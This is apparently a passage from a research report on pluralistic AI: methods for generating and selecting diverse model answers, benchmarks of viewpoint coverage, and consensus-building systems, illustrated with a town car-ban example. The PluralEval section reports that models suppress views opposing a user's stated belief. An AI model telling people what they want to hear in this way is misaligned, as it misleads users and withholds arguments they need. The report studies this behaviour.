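*Sampling with a plan.* Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, combine lists with random choices made outside the model:

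1. The model names several decisions that will shape the answer, without making them.
2. It lists distinct options for one decision, and ordinary software picks one at random, giving each option the same chance.
3. The model lists options for the next decision in light of the earlier choices, the software picks again, and so on.
4. The model proposes several complete plans that fit all the choices. The software picks one, and the model writes the answer.

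For the town, the decisions might be which goal matters most and how quickly to change the streets. If the software picks "trade" as the goal, the next list might include delivery windows, which would not have appeared under "clean air".

With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per prompt, the method produced 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling on open-ended chat requests. The researchers measured diversity with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the effectively different answers in a set, and excluded low-quality answers. List prompting came second, but the new method matched the variety of 256 list answers with only about 55. When the model chose from its own lists instead of leaving the choice to outside randomness, the score in a test with 128 answers fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because the model favoured options near the middle.

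These tests covered chat, fiction, images and proteins, but did not focus on political disagreement. Two arguments for a ban, one about air quality and one about road safety, could count as different answers even though they recommend the same thing. The advantage over lists grows with the number of answers, so a developer who needs only three may do nearly as well with a list. Since every option has the same chance, the number of candidates that support a view does not measure how many people hold it.

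Springer and colleagues build the planning step into the model. In the first stage of training, a short note on each document's topic and other features comes before the document, so the model learns to write varied notes. Later training teaches it to answer well for a given note, but doesn't directly train it on which notes to write. In one test, a small model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety that stories usually lose. Only a developer who controls the first stage of training can use the method.

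*Routing between models.* A developer with access to several models can send each question to the one most likely to give a good set of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models with a budget of 50 answers per question. The score was the total quality of the distinct answers, divided by the highest total that 50 answers could earn. On a set of real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%, and it was one of the smallest in the study. Picking the best model for each question with hindsight would have scored 33.0%. A trained router, which predicts the best model from the question alone, scored 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain.

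The router's answer sets contained about 38 distinct answers on average, against 43 for the best single model, but the answers had higher quality scores. On a second collection of questions, this router's advantage was not statistically significant, although another version of the router did slightly better. Routing also doesn't guarantee that any particular view appears, because the chosen model may leave it out.

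*Querying an ensemble.* If the developer has already trained an ensemble, the system can build a slate by querying each policy once. Halpern and colleagues suggest such slates for open-ended advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming. This is the most reliable method when the policies really disagree, but they hardly did in Halpern and colleagues' examples.

### Removing unreasonable answers and merging duplicates

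The software can remove weak candidates by scoring their quality. Liu and colleagues use a single reward model, which may be good enough for jokes and stories. But on a divisive question, such a model gives lower scores to answers that fewer people like. In the town, it would rank "open" last even if the answer were well argued. A developer therefore needs separate tests for quality and popularity.

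Deciding which answers belong in the Overton window is harder. "Open" qualifies if the developer requires at least 15% of residents to rank an answer first, but not if the threshold is 25%. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, also ask for whom an answer has to be reasonable, and point out that views enter and leave the window as circumstances change. For example, a ban might stop seeming extreme once a neighbouring town tries one.

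They don't think every view deserves equal treatment. A system can leave out a harmful view, or mention it as a risk or an objection without arguing for it. Somebody has to decide which views are harmful, and a developer should at least publish its rule for deciding and the reasons for it.

To merge duplicates, Liu and colleagues go through the candidates in order and keep each one only if its meaning differs from those already kept. The classifier they use to compare meanings agreed with human labels on 79% of pairs in an earlier test. Errors matter more in a short slate than in a list of 50, because wrongly merging two answers can remove a whole viewpoint, and a missed duplicate can take up a third of the slate.

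Even a perfect classifier would need a rule for how finely to divide views. "Admit cars only before ten" and "close the centre to cars from ten" are the same proposal, but "ban all cars" and "ban all cars except residents' own" could be one view or two. If the developer splits the ban into four versions and leaves "open" as one, the ban will take up most of the candidate list before selection starts.

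### Choosing which answers to show

Suppose the town's assistant can show only two answers. One way to choose them is greedy coverage. At each step, the software adds the answer that satisfies the most residents who aren't yet satisfied. The result depends on what "satisfies" means. If only a first choice counts, the software picks "ban" (45 residents in 100) and then "hours" (another 35). If a second choice also counts, "hours" satisfies everyone, and the two remaining answers tie for the second place on the slate.

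Under proportional representation, each answer on the slate must instead represent an equal share of the people, so with two answers and 100 residents, each represents 50. In the table, first, second and third choices again earn 3, 2 and 1 points, and residents are matched to answers in the way that earns the most points.

| Slate | See their first choice | See their first or second choice | Matched to their last choice | Average points when matched |
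|---|---|---|---|---|
| ban and hours | 80 | 100 | 0 | 2.75 |
| ban and open | 65 | 100 | 30 | 2.35 |
| hours and open | 55 | 100 | 30 | 2.25 |

All three slates satisfy everyone under the looser coverage standard, including the familiar "for and against" pair of "ban" and "open". But that pair represents the town badly, because only 20 residents prefer "open" and 30 who want limited hours have to count as its supporters to make up the 50.

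Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turn this idea into a procedure that can also write new statements. For n people and k statements, it works as follows:

1. Find the statement that some group of n/k people would rate most highly, judged by the least satisfied member of the group.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has k statements.

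The procedure guarantees balanced justified representation, which means two things. Each of the k statements represents an equal share of the n people. Also, no group of n/k or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their own assigned statements below it.

In the town, "ban" and "hours" tie in the first round, because either one gives the least satisfied of the 50 residents 2 points. If the procedure picks "ban", it sets aside the 45 residents behind policy A and five of those behind B. "Hours" is then the best statement for the other 50, so the slate is "ban" and "hours". If the procedure picks "hours" first, it picks "hours" again in the second round. That slate also meets the guarantee, so proportional representation alone doesn't ensure variety. Fish and colleagues describe a variant that forbids repeats.

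The guarantee also does little for small groups. The 20% of residents who prefer open roads are guaranteed a statement only if the slate has at least five, so that each represents 20% of residents or less. A developer who wants a three-statement slate to include every reasonable view has to make that a separate requirement.

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on views about abortion in the United States. One hundred people described their opinions in their own words. GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate new statements, and its predictions put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering method and had it write a statement for each group. The final slate had three pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement and one in between.

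A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the ratings. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing everyone's answers did almost as well, with 78. The procedure's theoretical guarantee assumes perfect predictions and perfect writing, so it does not strictly apply to either slate.

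For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a further check in which participants vote on the slate together with statements written by other participants. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements shows that it has failed a large enough group. This would suit a town consultation, because residents could reject an unrepresentative slate. People who ask an assistant private questions have no such vote, so the developer's choices stand unless someone else reviews them.

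### False balance

Two answers of equal length can suggest that two views have equal support. In the town, 80% of residents prefer a ban over open roads, but a slate with one paragraph for each option would suggest an even split.

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) illustrate the problem with nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A slate with two equally long statements covers everybody, but they call such a slate highly misleading. They instead divide the words in proportion to support, so the majority opinion gets nine-tenths of the space. A 100-word slate for the town would have about 45 words on the ban, 35 on limited hours and 20 on open roads.

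A system based on this principle was tested on patients' drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, the system was limited to 164 words, or four per resident. GPT-4o, rather than the residents themselves, rated how well the slate represented each resident on a scale from 1 to 6. The system averaged 3.54, and the alternatives averaged between 2.54 and 3.06.

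Giving each view space in proportion to its support is a sensible way to summarise what a town thinks. It's less suitable for advice, where a minority may have the better argument and need more than its share of space to make it. Answers with good evidence but few supporters would also get almost no space.

Another remedy is to give each view as much space as it needs and state its support in words, for example "45% of residents rank this first". The reader can then judge the arguments and the numbers separately. But the figures have to come from a survey that asked a named population for its first choices, since even a calibrated ensemble's weights may not match those choices. If there is no good survey, it would be more honest to say that the slate doesn't show how common each view is.

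### Ordering and labelling the answers

The order of answers matters if users stop reading early, and longer slates take more effort to read. If the developer puts the most popular view first, that view gains an advantage on top of having the most supporters. Randomising the order for each user avoids giving any view a fixed advantage, although each user still sees one view first.

Labels raise a bigger disagreement. Ratto and colleagues argue that an anonymous list of opinions hides where the opinions come from. They would tie each view to a social role, such as clinician, hospital administrator or patient advocate. By "role" they mean a position with particular duties, and they distinguish it from a demographic profile or a persona. A description of a role should include:

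- the position and the area in which it matters
- its duties and limits
- the kinds of evidence it can use
- its relation to other roles
- when it should defer to others, challenge them or refer a decision upwards.

In the town, the fire service has a duty to reach every building quickly, and it has records of response times. A resident learns more from this than from an unexplained statement that some people oppose a full ban. The resident can also see what might change the fire service's view. For example, it might not object if emergency vehicles could still enter.

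The proposal is theoretical, and Ratto and colleagues leave building and testing it to future work. It could bring back some of the problems of personas, because shopkeepers disagree with one another about cars and many residents have several roles. Somebody also has to choose the roles, and a slate without one for disabled residents could miss their needs. Ratto and colleagues recognise this, and recommend that systems record why they used a role and revise its description when the people concerned object.

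When an answer's label names only the position, the reasons below it can still mention people's roles. For example, the text under "limited hours" could explain that shops need deliveries and the fire service needs access.

### Several viewpoints in one reply

A single reply can also serve as a slate by presenting several viewpoints. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that ordinary training already pushes models toward such replies. They compared Llama 2, a base model from Meta, with its chat version on two sets of open-ended questions, sampling five answers per question from each. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the chat model's answers were more alike but also about 11 times as long. The base model usually answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model more often presented both sides.

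They also found that content in the base model's answers but missing from the chat model's longer reply tended to be unhelpful. In this report's terms, training reduced diversity across replies but increased it within each reply. This qualifies the evidence on narrowing, because five nearly identical replies may each contain several views.

However, a reply counts as "both" if it gives two sides, so one that covers a ban and open roads would count even if it never mentioned limited hours. The comparison also can't detect a view that both models omit. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests that such omissions are common, since the default answers of 21 models mostly reflected one side of two major divisions in people's values. Lake and colleagues mainly tested small models from 2023 and used GPT-4 to judge both helpfulness and coverage.

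*Modular Pluralism* (2024) was an early attempt to deliberately include more viewpoints in a single reply. It uses six small models fine-tuned on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into one reply. The system covered 27.8% more of the relevant values than the best alternative with one larger model, and 50.3% more with another. Human annotators and GPT-4 also judged its replies more pluralistic. Telling a model to reflect diverse perspectives was less reliable and often led to a rigid "on the one hand, on the other" structure.

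A developer can add a missing community by training another small model, without retraining the main one. But every question needs seven model calls, and the original six communities differ mainly in their politics, which might not predict what people think about cars in a town centre.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes OP-GRPO, a newer method that trains one model to do the whole job. The method starts with a collection of situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. The model writes several replies to each prompt, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

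The scoring depends on matching the model's perspectives to the references. A simple similarity score is unreliable here, because all the answers share words from the question, and several versions of one argument can match the same reference. The matching step therefore works as follows:

1. Hide common words from the question, such as "cars" and "centre".
2. Measure the similarity between every perspective in the reply and every reference.
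3. Accept a pair only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold.
4. Remove both from the pool and repeat until no acceptable pair remains.

Coverage is the share of references that find a match. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the reply divided by the total number it lists. Leaving out some steps in the scale, the reward is

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for correct format

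Suppose the town's references are "ban", "hours" and "open". A reply with three answers (a ban for clean air, a ban for safety, and limited hours) matches two of the three references. If the two ban answers count as duplicates, coverage and uniqueness are both 2/3, and the reply earns 1.2 before the format reward. A reply with all three views earns 1.8.

Fu and colleagues tested the models with a classifier that estimates how strongly a reply implies each reference perspective. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 27.2 before training, when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training without that request. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with an explicit request, and so did a version of *Modular Pluralism* with a newer main model.

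Much of the gain came from the matching step. On questions with five references, the trained model scored 54.6 with it and 39.4 without it. Removing the uniqueness reward barely changed coverage, but the replies kept getting longer during training and became more repetitive. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced the score to 43.7.

The main weakness is that a language model wrote the original reference perspectives and people only reviewed them afterwards, so they may favour majority values. The main test also uses the same kind of references as the training. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, a separate test of how well replies represent people's viewpoints, the 3-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.326 to 0.359, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, higher than every trained model. The method clearly teaches small models to list more perspectives, but the gain is much smaller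 on unfamiliar questions. A developer in the town would still need to ask residents which views the reply should contain.

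## Measuring how many viewpoints a reply covers

A developer who has a list of the views residents hold can check any reply against it. The check needs two scores, because a reply can leave out views people hold and can include views nobody holds.

### Coverage and validity

Let W be the set of viewpoints in the Overton window and R the set of distinct viewpoints in the reply. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define the two scores as follows:

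coverage = (number of viewpoints in both R and W) / (number of viewpoints in W)

validity = (number of viewpoints in both R and W) / (number of viewpoints in R)

People who evaluate search engines call the same quantities recall and precision. In the town, W contains "ban", "hours" and "open". Suppose there are also proposals that no resident holds or would defend, such as closing every shop in the centre.

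| Viewpoints in the reply | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| ban | 1/3 | 1 |
| ban, hours, open | 1 | 1 |
| ban, hours, open and three proposals nobody would defend | 1 | 1/2 |
| ban and one proposal nobody would defend | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A model trained only on coverage may learn to list every position it can think of, and one trained only on validity may learn to give one safe answer every time, because either strategy can earn a full score. OP-GRPO's reward, for example, penalises repetition but not a distinct view that nobody holds.

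Missed duplicates can also inflate validity. Suppose a reply proposes to "ban cars", "close the centre to cars" and "make the centre car-free", and adds one proposal that nobody would defend. Validity is 3/4 if the software counts all four separately, but 1/2 if it merges the three versions of the ban.

Both scores also depend on who proposed the viewpoints on the list and who judged them defensible, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A list taken from a survey will tend to miss answers that have good evidence but few supporters, so a reply that includes one would get an unfairly low validity score.

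### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about American politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and proceeded as follows:

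1. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words.
2. For each question, the participant read replies from eight language models and rated how well each one represented their own perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. The participant also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool that maps opinion in large groups. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
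5. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is 4 or more.
6. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

This produced 28,992 ratings, with about 60 people per question. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, because participants approved 85% of the statements by members of their own group and 49% of the statements by people outside it.

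The paper's example question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. The votes revealed six viewpoints. Suppose a reply covers two of them: support for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position that accepts some regulation but affirms gun rights, held by about 5%. Coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score, which counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, is about 0.66.

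These are the actual results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, not even the one that most participants held, because no group gave their replies an average rating of 4. Those replies may still have mentioned stricter laws.

A group's average rating can also fall below the threshold when most of its members are satisfied. If three members feel fully represented by a reply and rate it 5, but the other two rate it 1, the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint doesn't count as covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the scoring with thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0, and the top three models stayed the same.

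Very small groups are a bigger problem. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the method found 13 viewpoints. The reply from o4-mini covered five of them, for a score of 0.385, but those five accounted for 87% of the people who answered. The other eight viewpoints had about one person each, and one person in 60 is hardly the "significant share" that the definition of a reasonable answer requires. The unweighted score can therefore make a reply look much narrower than it is. The weighted score avoids this, but it gives little credit for including a real minority.

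OvertonBench doesn't measure validity. A reply loses nothing directly for including a view that no participant holds.

### What the eight models covered

The models date from late 2024 and early 2025. The scores below are adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
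| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The mean over all questions is 0.39. Replies that each covered exactly one viewpoint would average 0.169, so the models represent more than one view on average, but they miss most of the viewpoints the method found.

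Only DeepSeek V3 got a weighted score above 0.524, the score for a reply that covered only the largest group on each question. The other models therefore often failed to satisfy the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within a large group, because people who share a position can still disagree about whether a text expresses it well.

Only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average, so the overall ranking means little, but the differences between types of question are clearer. DeepSeek V3 was the best model on everyday questions and the worst on political ones, while o4-mini was the best on political questions and second to last on the others. Developers who want to use a model for local politics should therefore test it on that topic.

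A score of 1.0 is a theoretical maximum, and it's unclear how close a good human writer would come, because participants didn't rate any replies written by people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a method by Majer and colleagues for finding the perspectives in a collection of book reviews and comparing the models' coverage of them with that of an equally large sample of human texts.

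### Pooling the eight models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored the eight models together, counting a viewpoint as covered when any of them covers it. The score rises from an average of 0.39 to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. This suggests that a slate built from several models could represent many more people than one model's reply.

The gain is limited because the models cover many of the same viewpoints. If each had covered a random 39% of the viewpoints, independently of the others, the eight together would have covered about 98% (1 − 0.61⁸). They actually covered 69%, so they tended to satisfy and miss the same groups. A ninth model of the same kind would probably not cover much of the remaining 31%.

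The pooled score doesn't measure how well a slate represents people, though, because participants rated each reply separately rather than all eight together. A resident who finds one sympathetic paragraph among eight long replies might feel less well represented than the score implies, or might stop reading before reaching it. A slate could also represent someone better than its score implies, since two replies that each express half of their position might earn a 3 separately and a 4 together.

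Chance also raises the pooled figure, because each small group has eight opportunities to pass the threshold. A viewpoint with one holder, for example, counts as covered if that person gave a 4 to any of the eight replies. A developer who can show only three answers would also have to choose them without knowing how readers will rate them. A proper test would show people the finished slate and ask the same question about it.

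### Coverage and perceived neutrality

A model whose replies cover many viewpoints can still strike readers as politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked their coverage scores against an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Americans compared pairs of replies and judged which party each one favoured. Across the seven models and 15 political questions that appear in both studies, models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two measures. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

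A plausible explanation is that a reply such as "the town should balance access against air quality" favours nobody but may leave out the views of both motorists and the ban's supporters. A reply that argues properly for each position gives readers more to object to. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer can have no slant, and instead defines neutrality by whether people on opposing sides approve of the reply.

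However, seven models are too few to establish the pattern. With a sample that small, a correlation of −0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. The result is better evidence that coverage and neutrality are different properties than that increasing one reduces the other.

### An automated judge and later models

Collecting thousands of ratings for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other replies to the same question, and asked it to predict the rating of a new reply. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly better at predicting individual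 ratings.

The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each of the eight models. The main result was that the model rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order.

That figure is inflated because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in each run. When all the models are ranked by their scores from predicted ratings, which the paper also lists, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge may still be useful for discarding weak candidates during development, with human ratings for the finalists, as the paper recommends. It isn't reliable enough to determine which of two similar models covers more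 viewpoints.

The same caution applies to the scores of later models, which come from this judge and cover only the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini in the same ranking. These scores are no evidence that newer models represent more viewpoints. In June 2026 the project page of Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed only the original eight models. GPT-5.4's score in the OP-GRPO tests isn't comparable with these scores, because those tests used an adapted version of the benchmark.

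### Viewpoints from crowd discussions

Researchers can also find viewpoints in discussions that people have already had. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal conflict. Their method, PluralEval, has four steps:

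1. Split each comment into single opinions.
2. Group the opinions that say the same thing and summarise each group.
3. Ask a model for a list of opinions on the topic, for example ten, in one reply.
4. Have another language model judge which of the groups the reply expresses, then calculate coverage and validity.

Unlike OvertonBench, this method can penalise a reply for opinions that nobody in the discussion expressed. It also needs no new participants. Its disadvantage is that the people who hold a view don't judge whether the reply represents it. One reviewer asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring replies as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the crowd's viewpoints to judge this, and left it for future work. They did check the automated judge on 100 pairs of texts, where it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most of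 its errors were accepting opinions on the same topic that differed slightly in substance, so the coverage scores are probably somewhat too high.

The most important finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes. The models suppressed views that opposed the user's own, which is an example of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The user's belief also affected the models' judgement of what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 was asked which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt included the user's belief.

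This matters because people often mention their own position when they ask for advice. A resident who begins with "I drive to work every day" might see fewer arguments for the ban than a neighbour who asks a neutral question, although the driver is more likely to be unfamiliar with them. A score from neutral prompts would not reflect this difference. A developer building a slate could reduce the problem by removing the user's opinion from the question before sending it to the policies.

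Reddit users are not a representative sample of any town or country. The method would work with other sources, such as the written responses to the town's consultation.

### Whether models can tell viewpoints apart

Automated scoring depends on a language model recognising when two passages express the same view. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users organise arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The researchers knew which opinion each text came from, so they could mark the models' answers without asking anyone to label the texts.

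They gave 12 models and a human comparison group three tasks, with 500 examples of each:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a text to the opinion it came from | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Say which side most of the arguments support | 76.4% | 85.6% |

A different model came first in each task. The models, which include GPT-4o and several small open ones, are old, and current ones may do better. But people also counted correctly less than half the time and were off by about one opinion on average, so part of the difficulty is in the task itself. On trophy hunting, for example, Kialo lists "helps conservation efforts" and "benefits local communities" as separate opinions, and a text that mentions both could belong to either.

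Nie and colleagues found that 71.5% of the models' answers were too high on the 47 passages that every model miscounted. The models counted differences in wording as differences in opinion. A judge that does this would credit a reply with several views when it only restates one. If the same judge also wrote the list of viewpoints, the list would be too long, and a reply that covered every real view could still get a low score.

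The models also often misread texts that concede a point to one side before arguing for the other. Of the 34 passages that every model assigned to the wrong side overall, 20 had this structure. In the town example, a judge might read "a ban would clean the air, but it would ruin the shops" as support for the ban. Slates and balanced replies often contain such sentences, so developers should include them when they check a judge against human labels.

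### Mentioning both sides and recommending one

A reply can discuss the reasons behind several answers and still recommend only one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured both the reasons discussed and the options recommended in replies to 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options that favour different values from a set of four: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness. In one psychiatric emergency, holding the patient involuntarily favours benefit and avoiding harm, while discharge favours the patient's wishes and fairness.

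The researchers adapted the coverage score to count values instead of viewpoints. For each option, they calculated the share of its supporting values that the reply mentioned, then averaged the two shares. A reply to the psychiatric case that mentions benefit, harm and the patient's wishes, but not fairness, scores ½ × (2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. The average across 12 models was 0.86. A related score, based on how much of the reply discusses each value, was lower, averaging 0.61, possibly because the models wrote more about the values that supported their choice.

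By this measure the replies were broad, but the recommendations hardly varied. The researchers asked each model about every case ten times. For the typical model, at least nine of the ten recommendations were the same in 82% of the cases. Twenty-five American physicians who judged the same cases disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them favored the same option. The models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others.

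This is partly because the instructions told the models to advise as an experienced physician and choose one option. But when the researchers removed the requirement to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the two. A patient may need a clear recommendation, and a good physician also weighs both sides before giving one. Chandak and colleagues are concerned that one widely used model could give the same contestable advice to every patient in a similar situation.

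The town's developer needs to decide what the coverage score should count. The model might discuss clean air, deliveries and access for disabled residents, then recommend a ban to everyone who asks. If the score counts considerations, its reply scores very well. If the score counts the answers presented as reasonable choices, coverage is only 1/3, and diversity across replies is zero.

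## Distilling several answers into one consensus statement

A consensus statement gives every user the same text, rather than a slate of answers to choose from. For the town, that text might be a proposal to admit cars until ten in the morning, with exceptions for emergency vehicles and disabled drivers.

Most research on these statements involves groups of people who write down their own opinions. In a deployed assistant, the policies take the place of the people. The process has five steps:

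1. Collect the views. Each person writes an opinion, or each policy gives an answer with its reasons.
2. Draft candidates. A language model reads all the views and writes several statements, often 16.
3. Predict the ratings. A reward model estimates how much each person or group would agree with each draft.
4. Combine the predictions. A fixed rule turns them into one winning draft.
5. Revise. The people or policies criticise the winner, the model writes new drafts in response, and steps 3 and 4 run again.

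In the town, policies A, B and C would supply the views, their reward models would rate the drafts, and their weights would determine how much each rating counts.

### How the rule changes the result

Suppose the drafts are just the town's three answers. As before, "ban" wins if the rule counts first choices, and "hours" wins if it compares the drafts in pairs.

Counting first choices is weak because the result depends on how many versions of an idea the model happens to write. If it drafts two versions of the ban and the ban's supporters split 25% to 20% between them, "hours" wins with 35%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

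Other rules use the strength of the ratings. One picks the draft with the highest average rating, and another picks the draft whose lowest rating is highest. With the same points as before (3, 2 and 1), both rules pick "hours" in the town. They can pick different drafts when opinion is more polarised. In the divided town below, 55% rank the answers ban, hours, open, and 45% rank them open, hours, ban.

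| Rule | Town of the example | Divided town |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | ban (45%) | ban (55%) |
| Pairwise majority | hours | ban |
| Highest average | hours (2.35) | ban (2.10) |
| Highest minimum | hours (2) | hours (2) |

Three of the four rules select a ban for the divided town, where it is the option that 45% of residents like least. A developer who calls the winner a "consensus" should therefore publish the rule that picked it.

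### Training a model to find agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups to consider questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted statements for the group, and the members rated each draft on its quality and how much they agreed with it.

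The researchers fine-tuned the model on the drafts with the highest quality ratings. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model that reads one person's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that person would agree. The finished system writes 16 drafts and picks the one with the highest predicted welfare:

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people and uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement. These are the p-means from the work on portfolios, with p = 1 − α, so a larger α gives more weight to people with low predicted agreement.

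Participants preferred the system's statements to those the same model wrote with prompting alone more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite of the system's drafts to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time, although members had not written their opinions to win agreement. In about half of the discussions, at least one person started on the opposite side from the rest. In 41% of those discussions, everyone agreed at least somewhat with one of the drafts.

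A model could get such ratings by writing pleasant text that would suit any group. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. Those members rated the quality of the result about the same but agreed with it less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the system was using the opinions it received.

Changing α did not reliably change the group's average agreement or the agreement of its least satisfied member. One likely reason is that the drafts were already compromises. If all 16 drafts for the town proposed some form of limited hours, every rule in the table would pick limited hours. The choice of rule matters most when the drafts support different positions.

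### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The Habermas Machine adds real votes and a round of criticism to the earlier design. Group members, usually five, rank several statements, critique the winner in writing and then rank revised statements.

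One experiment, which left out the round of criticism, compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%, a modest lead for the machine. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which tends to raise ratings, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and no better or worse at including the minority's view.

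Across three sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised after criticism to the original 64–68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever came after more effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Participants also rated their own positions before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of the group on one side from the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Positions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won, so the procedure may matter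 more than the AI.

*Minority views.* On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority position. To measure their influence, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position. That weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques.

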